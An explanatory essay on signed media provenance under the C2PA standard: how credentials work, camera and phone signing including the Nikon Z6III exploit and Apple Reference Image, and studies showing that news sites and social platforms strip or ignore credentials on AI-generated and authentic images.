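# Why signed provenance for media has struggled to be adopted, and the lessons for attesting AI output

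## How a signed photograph or video works

Signed provenance records a digital file's origin and history in a form that strangers can check. A camera, editing program or AI image generator attaches a short account of how a photo or video was made and what has happened to it since, then seals the account with a digital signature, a mathematical code that exposes tampering. The account does not establish whether what the photo or video shows is true.

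The main open standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publicly calls the signed record a Content Credential, or credential for short. Makers of cameras, phones, AI generators and social platforms have adopted the standard unevenly since 2021. By the time a picture reaches a viewer, the credential is often missing, or nobody looks at it, or the people who do look read more into it than it contains. Signed records can also be used for text from AI models and the actions of AI agents, and much of the technology would carry over, along with its problems.

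### Origins

Adobe started the Content Authenticity Initiative with Twitter and The New York Times in November 2019 to promote wider use of provenance metadata, which is data about a file that travels with it. Project Origin, a separate alliance, worked on the same problem. C2PA followed in February 2021. According to Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded it as a project under the Linux Foundation. C2PA writes the specification, while the Content Authenticity Initiative campaigns for its adoption. C2PA released a draft in September 2021 and announced the first finished specification in January 2022. The current version is 2.5, from October 2026. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 from January 2026, describes the structure in detail.

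On its fifth anniversary, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard. That figure does not measure how many pictures reach a viewer with a credential still attached.

The specification's standard example is a person taking a photograph with a camera that signs it, which gives an honest maker a way to show the file's history. As image generators became common, C2PA put more weight on a second use, in which the generator attaches a credential recording that a model made the picture. Version 2.1 (September 2024) required signers to record whether they had created a file or opened an existing one, and tied that record more closely to a code for the kind of source. C2PA (2024) presented these changes, in slides for the web standards body W3C, as a better way to identify uses of AI. Signers can now also mark AI use on each action, which C2PA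 says lets one file distinguish a human-made original from a later AI-assisted edit.

Both uses rely on the same mechanism, but a photographer with a genuine picture wants the credential to stay attached, while someone passing off a generated picture as real wants it removed.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, the hash function that C2PA recommends in its implementation guidance, always gives 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. If a photo has the same hash on Friday as it had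 on Monday, it is the same photo, bit for bit.

However, any change to a file changes its hash. Saving a JPEG again at slightly lower quality, which no viewer would notice, changes the hash as completely as pasting in a new face. Many of the problems with credentials stem from this sensitivity.

A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter the photo and record the new hash. A digital signature prevents this. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. A checking program takes the message, the signature and the public key, and accepts the signature only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. Without the private key, a forger cannot make a new signature that passes this check.

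A public key is only a number, and a forger can make a new key pair in a second, so the key alone does not show who signed the file. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to a named holder until an expiry date. It is issued by a certificate authority, a body that checks applicants. If the key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, withdrawing it before it expires. Credentials use X.509 certificates, a format that web browsers and signed PDFs have relied on for decades (C2PA, 2025). The checking program also needs a trust list, which names the authorities it should believe, so the choice of authorities on that list matters a great deal.

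### What a manifest holds

The data structure that holds a credential is the manifest. It consists of assertions, a claim and a signature.

An assertion is a labelled statement about the file. It can record which device took the picture and where, include a thumbnail, or list the edits a program made. C2PA counts 20 standard assertions in its specification, and companies may define others. Two are compulsory in an ordinary manifest. The actions assertion must record whether the signer created the file or opened an existing one. If the signer created the file with content already in it, the assertion must also include a code for the source of that content, which is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for an image generator's output. The other compulsory assertion contains the hash of the file, which C2PA calls a hard binding.

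The claim is essentially a list. For each assertion it gives an address and a hash, and it also names the device or program that made the manifest. The signer signs the claim and nothing else, so the protection runs in a chain. Write H for the hash function and h for the hash of the picture data. The first assertion, A₁, contains h. The claim C contains H(A₁), H(A₂) and so on, and the signing software computes the signature from C and the private key:

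picture → h in A₁ → H(A₁) in C → signature on C

If a forger alters a pixel, the picture's hash changes and no longer matches the h in A₁. If the forger corrects A₁, H(A₁) changes and no longer matches the value in C. If the forger then corrects C, the signature becomes invalid, and the forger can't replace it without the signer's key.

The signer vouches for only some of the assertions in a manifest. C2PA divides the claim's list into "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, and "gathered" assertions, which the signing software received from elsewhere in the workflow. Anything a person typed in belongs with the gathered assertions, so a valid manifest can contain a photographer's name or a caption that the signer does not vouch for.

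The hash does not cover the whole file. The manifest usually sits inside the file it describes (in a JPEG, before the image data), so a hash that covered the manifest would have to cover itself. The signing program therefore leaves a gap for the manifest, hashes everything outside the gap, and then fills it. The hash assertion records the gap as an exclusion. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, from May 2025, also allowed signers to exclude the sections of a file that hold older kinds of metadata. Signers must make sure that changing the excluded bytes cannot alter how software interprets the file. A matching hash shows, at most, that the protected parts of the file are unchanged.

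Video signing works the same way but requires more bookkeeping. MP4 and related formats divide a file into units called boxes. A signer can store one hash for all the data or separate hashes for portions of it. Separate hashes let a player check the opening of a long film before the rest has downloaded. For live streams, version 2.3 includes a method for putting a manifest in each segment.

A signer can also add a trusted timestamp. The owner of a camera or computer can set its clock to any time, so the signing software sends a hash of the signature to an outside timestamping authority, which signs the hash together with the date and time and returns the result. If the authority is honest, this proves that the signature existed by that time, though the photograph may be much older.

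Without a timestamp, a manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires or the authority revokes it. The timestamp's main use is to prevent this by letting a validator (the tool that checks credentials) establish years later that the certificate was valid when the signer used it. C2PA encourages timestamps but does not require them, partly because a camera in the field may be offline. Another program can add the missing timestamp later, provided, as C2PA notes, that the certificate has not expired.

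### The edit history

When an editing program changes a signed picture, the old hash no longer matches it. A program that supports the standard therefore writes a new manifest with a new hash and signs it with its own key. The old manifest normally stays in the file beside the new one. An assertion called an ingredient points to the earlier file and records its relation to the present one. The relation is "parentOf" for a direct predecessor, "componentOf" for a part such as a clip in a montage, and "inputTo" for a prompt or starting image given to an AI generator. A validator reconstructs the edit history by starting with the latest manifest, which C2PA calls the active manifest, and following the ingredients back.

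That history is a little weaker than it looks, because a validator has only the latest version of the picture to compare with a hash. It can still check the signatures on the older manifests, but the editing program has to verify that the original picture matches its manifest when it opens the file, and record the result. C2PA made this check compulsory in version 2.1. Everyone who receives the file later relies on the program having done it properly.

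C2PA recommends that programs add a new manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, rather than after every brush stroke, because each manifest requires a signature and sometimes a call to an online service. The level of detail in the history depends on how much the program records in the manifest's list of actions.

### One news photograph from camera to feed

C2PA's guidance includes the example of a newspaper desk cropping a photojournalist's signed picture. The same picture can illustrate the whole process.

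The photojournalist photographs a demonstration. The camera records its model, the location and a thumbnail as assertions, hashes the image data, signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the JPEG. A validator that reads this file would report one manifest, an intact signature, image data that match the hash, and the signer named in the camera's certificate. If that certificate leads back to an authority on the validator's trust list, the signer counts as trusted. If it does not, the validator can still confirm that the signature is intact, but the signer does not count as trusted.

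The newspaper's picture desk opens the file in an editing program and crops out a parked van at the left edge. The program records the camera's file as the parent, records the crop, hashes the new image and signs the new manifest. The validator would now report two manifests. The current picture matches the hash from the editing program, which is the latest signer, and the camera's signature on the earlier manifest is still valid. The earlier manifest includes a thumbnail, so a reader could still see the van.

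The newspaper's publishing system then makes a smaller copy for the web and signs a third manifest in the newspaper's name. It also deletes the location, because publishing it might endanger people in the picture. The deletion doesn't break the camera's signature, because the signature covers only the claim, and the claim contains just a hash of the location assertion. The third manifest declares the deletion, so the validator would report three manifests, the newspaper as the latest signer, and one redacted assertion.

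The newspaper could instead have discarded both earlier manifests and published the picture with only its own. A validator would then report a single valid manifest, with no trace of the camera or the crop. C2PA generally advises against replacing manifests but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of capture and editing.

Finally, a reader posts the picture on a social platform, which scales it down and compresses it again. The picture looks the same, but its bytes have changed. Often the platform has also dropped the manifest along with the other metadata, so the validator finds no credential, just as it would for an anonymous forgery. If the platform copied the old manifest into the new file, the hash fails, and the validator reports that the picture does not match its credential. A failed hash does not show whether the image was harmlessly recompressed or doctored, so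 the honest photograph looks worse than one that was never signed. The full history would reach the viewer only if the platform also signed the picture, adding a fourth manifest that recorded the re-encoding.

### What a valid credential proves

Since version 2.1, the specification has distinguished several verdicts. A manifest can be well-formed, valid or trusted, and the file itself can be valid. According to C2PA, the checks establish that the provenance information has the right form and has not been tampered with, that its signer is associated with a known trust list, and that it belongs to the file in question. C2PA states explicitly that it does not judge whether the information is true.

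If the newspaper's file passes every check, then someone who could use a particular private key signed the latest claim, an authority on the trust list had linked that key to the newspaper, and the protected parts of the file have not changed since. A timestamp shows the latest date on which the signature could have been made. The checks cannot show who used the key, because a thief who has it produces signatures that look just like the newspaper's. When a camera signs a file, the signature also does not show who pressed the shutter.

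The camera signs the image data from its sensor, but no part of the manifest tests what was in front of the lens. Every validator report along the route would be the same if the photographer had asked a demonstrator to throw a stone a second time for a better angle, or if the camera had been pointing at a high-quality screen.

The signer may also be wrong or lying. An editing program can describe heavy retouching as a crop and sign that description, and the signature will still verify. C2PA's own guidance gives an example in which a man takes a woman's old video of civil unrest, replaces her manifest with his own, and presents the footage as recent. His manifest is properly signed, and its hash matches the video. A news producer discovers the deception by recovering her earlier manifest, which has an older timestamp, from an outside repository. If she had not deposited a copy there, the producer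 could not have detected the deception from the signatures.

A file's history can also have gaps in the middle, when the file passes through a program that does not update the manifest and later gets a new credential from someone else. C2PA holds that such a file can still be trusted if its latest signer is trusted. This is reasonable when the signer is a newspaper that checks its pictures and the reader already trusts it, but an unfamiliar signer gives the reader very little reason to trust the file.

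Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. The specification's glossary defines "authenticity" as a property made up of facts that software can verify as untampered. The photograph of the restaged stone-throw is authentic by that definition, but few newspaper readers would call it that. A missing credential is just as easy to misread. The standard is opt-in, so many genuine pictures never had a credential, and the picture of the demonstration could lose its own in an ordinary upload.

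## Signing at the moment of capture in cameras and phones

Every later manifest in the demonstration picture's history builds on the camera's signature. How much to trust that signature depends on where the camera keeps its key and what happens to the picture before the camera signs it.

### From the sensor to the signature

A camera normally signs a photo after processing the sensor data, because the hash in the manifest has to match the finished JPEG. Each point on the sensor measures the brightness of only one colour, so a processor estimates the other two from neighbouring points, a step known as demosaicing. The processor then corrects for the lens, adjusts brightness and colour, and compresses the result into a JPEG. Phones do much more processing, often merging several exposures into one.

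A forger who alters the image data before the camera signs it can therefore get a false picture signed. Apple (2026), describing its own rival system, says an attacker could feed false pixel data into the connection between sensor and processor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture just before it is signed. Signing the sensor's raw values would prevent both attacks, but the processor then changes those values, so the signature would not match the picture people see.

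The key itself is easier to protect. A secure chip or a secure enclave (a walled-off part of the main processor) can create a private key and never release it. The signing program sends in a hash and gets a signature back, so a thief who copies everything in the camera's memory still does not have the key. However, the chip receives only the hash, which does not show whether it came from a photograph, so any program that can reach the chip can get a signature on any data. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, found that most platforms can keep a key from leaving the hardware but have very limited means of stopping an unauthorised program from using it there.

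### Why a cloud service is easier to secure

A company that runs a commercial AI image generator usually makes and signs each picture in a data centre, on machines it controls. The administrators want the service to work properly, and a customer who wants a false credential has no access to the key. The administrator of a camera or laptop is usually its owner, who may be the person who wants the false credential. Young and colleagues point out that most current operating systems let the owner replace, modify or debug any program on the machine, including the one that writes the manifest. An owner who tampered with that program could make the device sign a claim that a generated picture came through the lens, and a validator would find a trusted signer and a matching hash.

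Moving the signature to the cloud does not by itself solve this for photographs, because the server would still get the pixels from the camera and could not check them independently.

Young and colleagues consider secure signing relatively tractable on phones. Android and iOS shield a program from other apps and from the phone's owner, and can detect whether someone has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. They can also report cryptographically that the expected signing program is running unmodified. Secure signing is much harder on PCs, because most applications would need substantial rebuilding to run partly inside an enclave. Among cameras, Young and colleagues distinguish low-end compacts from the high-end models that news photographers use, which may have secure chips.

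The study concludes that high-confidence results are not feasible when a conventional offline device adds the provenance, and that makers need to build secure enclaves into the hardware. "High-confidence" means that a validator can establish with certainty, under defined conditions, that the statements about a file's origin and changes hold. The study bases this conclusion on an analysis of designs and possible attacks. Microsoft has a stake in the conclusion because it signs AI output in its own cloud, and the study warns that weak signing on devices could damage the reputation of cloud-hosted provenance. The technical argument still seems sound. Apple, which sells devices, makes much the same criticism of cameras that sign at the end of processing, though it also has a product to promote.

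Photographers need local signing. Young and colleagues accept that online services will be neither feasible nor desirable in many high-risk situations, and that people with interrupted internet access need their own secure devices.

C2PA responded in 2025 by launching a conformance programme that assesses products and assigns each an assurance level based on how well it protects its signing key and the software around it. The certificate records the level, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected phone from a program on an ordinary laptop. The programme began with two levels. The stricter one, Level 2, requires a phone to keep its keys in hardware and prove to the certificate authority that its signing software is intact. Google announced in September 2025 that the camera app on its Pixel 10 phone had reached Level 2.

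The security level in a certificate helps viewers only if someone acts on it. When Young and colleagues wrote, C2PA had no guidance on how the level should affect what people see. One platform might display the level while another hid weakly protected manifests, and they expected such differences to confuse people. A platform that ignored the levels would show a credential from a poorly secured program the same way as one from a phone with a security chip.

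### Which cameras and phones sign

Camera makers first added signing to expensive models for professionals, and they brought it to some existing cameras by updating the firmware, the software that runs the camera. Phones followed in 2025.

| Maker | First devices with C2PA signing | Date | Conditions at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leica | M11-P | October 2023 | Built in; the photographer switches it on |
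| Sony | α1 and α7S III, through firmware | Spring 2024 | Licence required; selected news organisations first |
| Samsung | Galaxy S25 | Early 2025 | Only pictures that the phone's AI tools generate or edit |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, through firmware | Summer 2025 | Activation required; news organisations first |
| Google | Pixel 10 | August 2025 | On by default for photos from the camera app |
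| Nikon | Z6III, through firmware | August 2025 | Certificate on request; suspended the next month |

On cameras, photographers have to switch signing on or apply for it. The manufacturers designed it with news agencies in mind. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* lists partnerships between Sony and the Associated Press, Canon and Reuters, and Nikon and Agence France-Presse. Opt-in signing suits newsrooms, which can manage licences and certificates for their staff, but it does little for a bystander who films something important, almost certainly on a phone.

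Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches a credential to a picture when someone has used its AI tools on it and leaves ordinary photos unsigned, while Google's Pixel 10 also signs ordinary photos automatically. A viewer who learned what a credential usually means from one phone would therefore misread pictures from the other.

### The Nikon Z6III

The Z6III became the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service, then in public beta, when Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the camera on 27 August 2025 (Nikon, 2025). Photographers had to register with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, apply for a digital certificate and load it onto the camera. Nikon said they could then prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera. It also warned that there were some restrictions on shooting while the function was on, and that the camera would not embed provenance in pictures edited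 on the camera itself.

Within about a week, Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, found a way round it. The Z6III has a multiple exposure mode, which blends several frames into one picture and can use a file already on the memory card as one of them. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, Horshack took an unsigned file from one Z6III, showing a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!", and used it in a multiple exposure on a second Z6III that had signing enabled. The second camera added nothing visible to the blend, but it signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted it. With more effort, Horshack later got a signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a jet.

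Horshack got the camera to sign a false statement without breaking any cryptography. The camera used its genuine key, the hash matched the picture, and Nikon had arranged the certificate. The statement was false because the firmware treated the output of the multiple exposure mode as a fresh capture, even though the visible part came from somewhere else. Horshack used an ordinary menu function and didn't need to modify the camera's software, the danger that Young and colleagues stress most. A better-protected key would have made no difference, since Nikon's own firmware requested the signature.

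Young and colleagues touch on this kind of failure when they write that a secure signing system must also account for what goes into the enclave. That is a large job for a camera maker, which has to examine every function that can supply a picture to the signing software, including functions its engineers designed long before anyone thought of signing. PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse unsigned frames in multiple exposures. Horshack suggested that it should not sign multiple exposures at all, which would have inconvenienced photographers very little.

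Cleaning up afterwards was harder. Nikon suspended the service, then emailed users to say that it had discovered the problem on 4 September and would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that users could no longer rely on the credentials as proof of provenance. Revocation applies to certificates, so genuine photographs from that period lost their proof of provenance along with any false ones. It also did not reach every camera. According to heise, a Z6III that already had the function and had not since connected to Nikon's cloud kept signing pictures, and common checking tools kept accepting them.

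More than a year later, the service does not appear to have returned. *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026), a post on the independent news site Nikon Rumors, described it as still disabled on 25 August 2026. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III that October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) include nothing about signing. Nikon had promised to announce any resumption through Nikon Imaging Cloud.

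### Apple Reference Image

On 9 September 2026, a year after Nikon's attempt, Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max with an opt-in camera mode called Apple Reference Image. Its process starts much closer to the sensor than Nikon's and produces a protected picture that a viewer can compare with the ordinary photo. The mode works only with the main camera on those two phones.

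When the photographer turns the mode on, the sensor restarts in a special state in which, Apple says, its own firmware cannot modify the pixel data. The sensor signs that data immediately after capture. The Secure Enclave, a protected processor in the iPhone, separately signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as focal length and digital zoom. Apple calls the resulting package a secure digital negative. The sensor's signature will not match false data injected on the way to the processor or by a compromised operating system.

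The package also contains two times from Apple's timestamp service. The phone requests a signed time token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. After taking a picture, it requests another. If the two tokens are from 14:00 and 14:10, the picture must have been taken between those times. C2PA's trusted timestamp sets only the latest time the picture could have been taken. An iPhone without a connection can add the second token later, according to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), although the interval would then be wider.

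Apple turns the negative's raw values into a picture in its cloud. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026), citing a privacy notice in a test version of the software, described this as a separate step that the user starts by tapping a badge on the photo. The phone uploads the negative to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple built so that nobody, including Apple, can see the data it processes. The servers check the signatures, confirm that the sensor and the Secure Enclave belong to the same iPhone, and then produce a JPEG. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG with a combination of RSA, a long-established method, and a newer method that should withstand quantum computers.

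This arrangement largely meets the objections to signing on a device. The phone does only what has to happen at the sensor, and the processing runs on machines where the phone's owner has no administrator access. A file from a memory card would have no sensor signature, so the Z6III's failure has no direct counterpart in the design as Apple describes it. Apple says that outside experts can examine the software that develops the negatives. The custom sensor will presumably be harder to inspect, and most of what anyone knows about its security so far comes from Apple.

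Apple says it can revoke a single photo or every photo from a particular sensor (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*), whereas Nikon revoked the certificates of all its users. Apple's servers also give each picture a confidence score based on whether it has the characteristics Apple expects from its hardware. Because Apple's service adds the final signature, the published picture contains no public credential for the photographer, and an outsider should not be able to tell whether two pictures came from the same phone.

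At launch, Apple left the feature out in China, citing regulatory requirements. In the EU, users of the new phones could not capture reference images, but people with current Apple software could develop and view them.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Sam Gregory of WITNESS, an organisation that supports people who film human-rights abuses, welcomes the feature but notes unanswered questions. He recalls that he and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years earlier, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. They put the idea to Apple around 2016. Developers have been more sceptical. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that commenters on Hacker News and Reddit raised the possibility of photographing a screen, and pointed out that the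 promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. The screen objection applies to any camera that signs photos.

Reference Image does not appear to work with C2PA, and Apple presents it as an alternative to systems based on that standard. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a 'This Is Real' Button in iOS 27* concluded from the test software that the feature did not use Content Credentials, and InfoQ also read the published design as a move away from C2PA. Other companies' apps can display reference images through programming interfaces in iOS, iPadOS and macOS, but these interfaces do not make the pictures readable to a C2PA validator. A newsroom that receives pictures from both a Pixel and an iPhone may have to support both schemes.

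The two schemes also treat editing differently. C2PA's edit history depends on each program declaring its own changes. Apple objects that a compromise anywhere along the chain can corrupt that history without viewers being able to tell. This is mostly fair, although a thumbnail or a deposited copy of an earlier manifest can sometimes expose a false entry. Apple's scheme does not record edits. It preserves one unalterable picture and leaves the viewer to compare it with the edited version. Apple planned to add Google's SynthID watermark for AI edits in a later update.

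For the demonstration photograph, C2PA's history would show that the picture desk cropped the left edge, provided the editing program recorded the crop accurately. With Apple's method, the viewer would see the whole frame, including the van, whatever the editing program had recorded. That is stronger evidence of what the camera captured, but it gives the newspaper less control. If the picture desk had blurred a demonstrator's face for safety, a C2PA manifest could record the blur, and the newspaper could leave out the earlier thumbnail. Apple's reference image would show the face, so the newspaper could not publish this stronger evidence without exposing the demonstrator.

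## How credentials are lost between the file and the viewer

The photograph of the demonstration leaves the newspaper's publishing system with three manifests, but most people will see it only after a delivery network and a social platform have also handled it. A viewer may find no credential for any of four reasons: nobody attached one, a program removed it on the way, the platform received it but never looked for it, or the platform read it but did not show it to the viewer. All four look the same on a phone screen, and a company that fixes one may leave the viewer no better off.

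### Why ordinary handling removes a credential

A news site rarely sends readers the exact file its editors approved. Most large sites use a content delivery network (CDN), a company that keeps copies of their pictures on servers close to readers. The CDN often shrinks each picture to fit the screen or converts it to a more compact format, which involves decoding the picture into pixels and writing them into a new file. The new file lacks the manifest, and a copy of the old manifest would fail the hash check, so someone has to sign the new version.

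Fastly, which runs a content delivery network, warns that resizing, reformatting or optimizing an image can strip or invalidate its C2PA metadata. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, advises publishers to sign every size of a picture that their systems produce and to configure those systems not to strip the credentials.

Some software deletes metadata on purpose, because a photo's coordinates can reveal where the photographer lives and because busy sites pay to transmit the extra data. A program that deletes all metadata removes the credential along with the location. C2PA's redaction feature lets a program remove the location and keep the credential, but only if the program supports the standard.

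IPTC calls C2PA metadata "removable by design" and reasonably argues that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files. But in the same guidance, IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. These positions are hard to reconcile while routine resizing removes credentials from authentic pictures.

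A screenshot loses the credentials because the phone or computer saves the pixels on the display as a new picture, with no link to the original file. Young and colleagues suggest that editing tools and platforms should preserve manifests, which would help with uploads but not with screenshots.

### Files that never had a credential

Most photographs have no credential to lose, since few cameras sign by default. In 2025 the software company Digimarc released a browser extension that displayed the credentials of pictures on web pages. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* judged it mostly useless after two weeks of testing, because hardly any photos online had credentials. Camera makers told PetaPixel they were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while the publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it.

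Whether an AI-generated file carries a credential has depended on how the user obtains it. AI generators should be an easier case, because one company controls the whole process up to the download. When OpenAI released its Sora video app in autumn 2025, it said it added credentials to all Sora videos. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version for software developers added neither a credential nor a visible watermark. A few months later, The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* described a quick test in which a video had a credential when saved with Sora's download button, but not when saved with the browser's "Save as" command. The web page was presumably playing a separate copy that OpenAI had not signed.

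OpenAI seems to have closed the first of these gaps. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and inspected each file (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). The Sora video, made through OpenAI's developer playground, had a credential. So did ten other files, from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, Runway and ChatGPT. Four files had only other machine-readable metadata, and the two from Luma had only a visible watermark.

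One of the four came from Meta AI. Meta joined C2PA's steering committee in September 2024, according to C2PA (2024), and was still a member in July 2026. In March 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found that Meta did not seem to be adding credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site. The image that Rijsbosch and colleagues generated six months later had none either. Meta does mark these images as AI-generated in a metadata field that IPTC defined. The field can hold the same code that other companies put inside a C2PA manifest, but it is unsigned, so anyone can change it without leaving a trace.

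### What news sites deliver

IPTC's Metawatch project measures how much metadata reaches readers of news sites. Each month a crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher on a list of major publishers and examines each article's lead image. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of the 6,845 images in the July 2026 run (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another was attached to an image that had changed after signing, which IPTC says typically happens when a CDN re-encodes it.

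OpenAI had signed six of the 15 pictures, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. No camera maker or newspaper was among the signers, although a camera's earlier manifest could sit beneath one of Adobe's. IPTC's four were on its own website, which the crawler also visits, so the news outlets in the sample contributed only 11. The standard began largely as a way for honest photographers to show how they made their pictures, but on these pages it was more often used to identify pictures from an AI company.

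The newest run of IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), from 1 November 2026, covered 7,350 images from 477 publishers in 122 countries. About 40 of them (0.54%) had credentials. That share has more than doubled since July, but it still amounts to only one signed lead image in nearly 200 articles. Four of the five images sampled from IPTC's own site in November had manifests, but all four failed validation for a reason outside the crawler's named categories. The fault could lie with the site, its delivery network or the crawler.

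IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that a crawl of published images cannot distinguish credentials that were removed from credentials that were never attached. Cameras write older kinds of metadata, such as the exposure time, into practically every photo, yet 89.3% of the images in the September run had no embedded metadata at all. Most of those that began as photographs must have passed through software that deleted the metadata, and the same software would probably have deleted a credential.

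The figures in IPTC's *CDN analysis* suggest that much of the metadata loss happens before pictures reach a delivery network. Only 4.8% of pictures delivered through Fastly and 7.4% of those delivered through Cloudflare had any of IPTC's metadata fields, but the share was still only 12.8% where the crawler identified no delivery network. Publishers' own systems, or those of their suppliers, are the most likely cause of this earlier loss.

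The situation has not improved much over time, either. The image-tracking company IMATAG found in 2018 that 80% of editorial images had no embedded metadata. IPTC's newer figure is worse, even though IMATAG's sample included minor pictures from each page as well as lead images, which should have made IPTC's figure better by comparison. A publisher can fix this if it wants to. IMATAG found credit information on none of USA Today's images in 2019, and IPTC found it on 95% in September 2026. The Washington Post went from 31% to zero over the same period. Across IPTC's first four runs of 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

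Some delivery networks have started to help publishers preserve credentials. Cloudflare added support for them to its image service in February 2025. According to heise, the service gives each resized version its own credential, which a reader can use to identify the original image. Fastly's image optimizer now supports C2PA too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials* noted that about 20% of the web uses Cloudflare, but that figure counts sites that use Cloudflare for anything. PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) explains that a customer has to use Cloudflare Images and turn on a setting called Preserve Content Credentials.

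### What platforms discard on upload

Social platforms recompress almost everything users post, and they have mostly discarded the credential in the process. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a credential listing OpenAI and the use of generative AI, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. None kept the credential or let users see it. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, with a note reading "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. The note did not mention AI.

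One video gives some evidence of whether a platform strips credentials, because the platform's software normally treats every upload of the same type alike. It can't show how often the platform fails to label AI content. Google (which owns YouTube), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn) all sat on C2PA's steering committee at the time.

The practice had changed little a year later. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026, then downloaded the posts wherever the platform allowed. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey from October 2026, likewise lists "most upload paths" among the things that strip credentials.

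TikTok's AI labels are more useful than the other platforms' because TikTok seems to write them consistently into the file, with a C2PA credential, so the information survives if somebody downloads the video and posts it elsewhere. YouTube did this for only some of the downloaded posts. Even with TikTok, the original credential from the generator or camera is usually lost, so the viewer has to rely on what TikTok recorded.

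### Credentials that platforms receive but do not read

A platform can read a file's credential before recompressing the file, display a label based on it, and then delete the credential. The share of AI-generated uploads that get a label therefore gives some idea of how well platforms read the credentials they receive. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied the policies of 40 platforms. Nine said they looked for signals such as watermarks and credentials, and 13 said they labelled AI content automatically.

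Indicator tested five platforms that had promised to label AI-generated content. Over three weeks in 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

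For the second audit, published in March 2026, Indicator uploaded more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools to the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%, and Instagram had the lowest, with labels on 15 of 105 images. Labelling depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used for the upload.

IPTC (2026) analysed the results and attributed the differences between generators to which metadata each platform could read. Instagram seemed to read IPTC's plain metadata field and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Instagram therefore recognised some of Meta AI's images, and LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds of metadata, but Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and Pinterest's software could read only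 OpenAI's simpler manifests. A file could thus carry a valid declaration that it was AI-generated and get no label, because the platform did not check that type of metadata or could not parse it.

IPTC recommends that generators write the declaration in both places, which would take almost no effort. This would help platforms label AI images but do little for a photographer who needs a verifiable signature.

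Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a newer test in September 2026, seven weeks after EU rules on marking AI output began to apply. They posted from an empty account with standard settings and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours. YouTube accepted only the videos, which left 59 uploads in all. The platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's second audit, March 2026 | Labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count, September 2026 |
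|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

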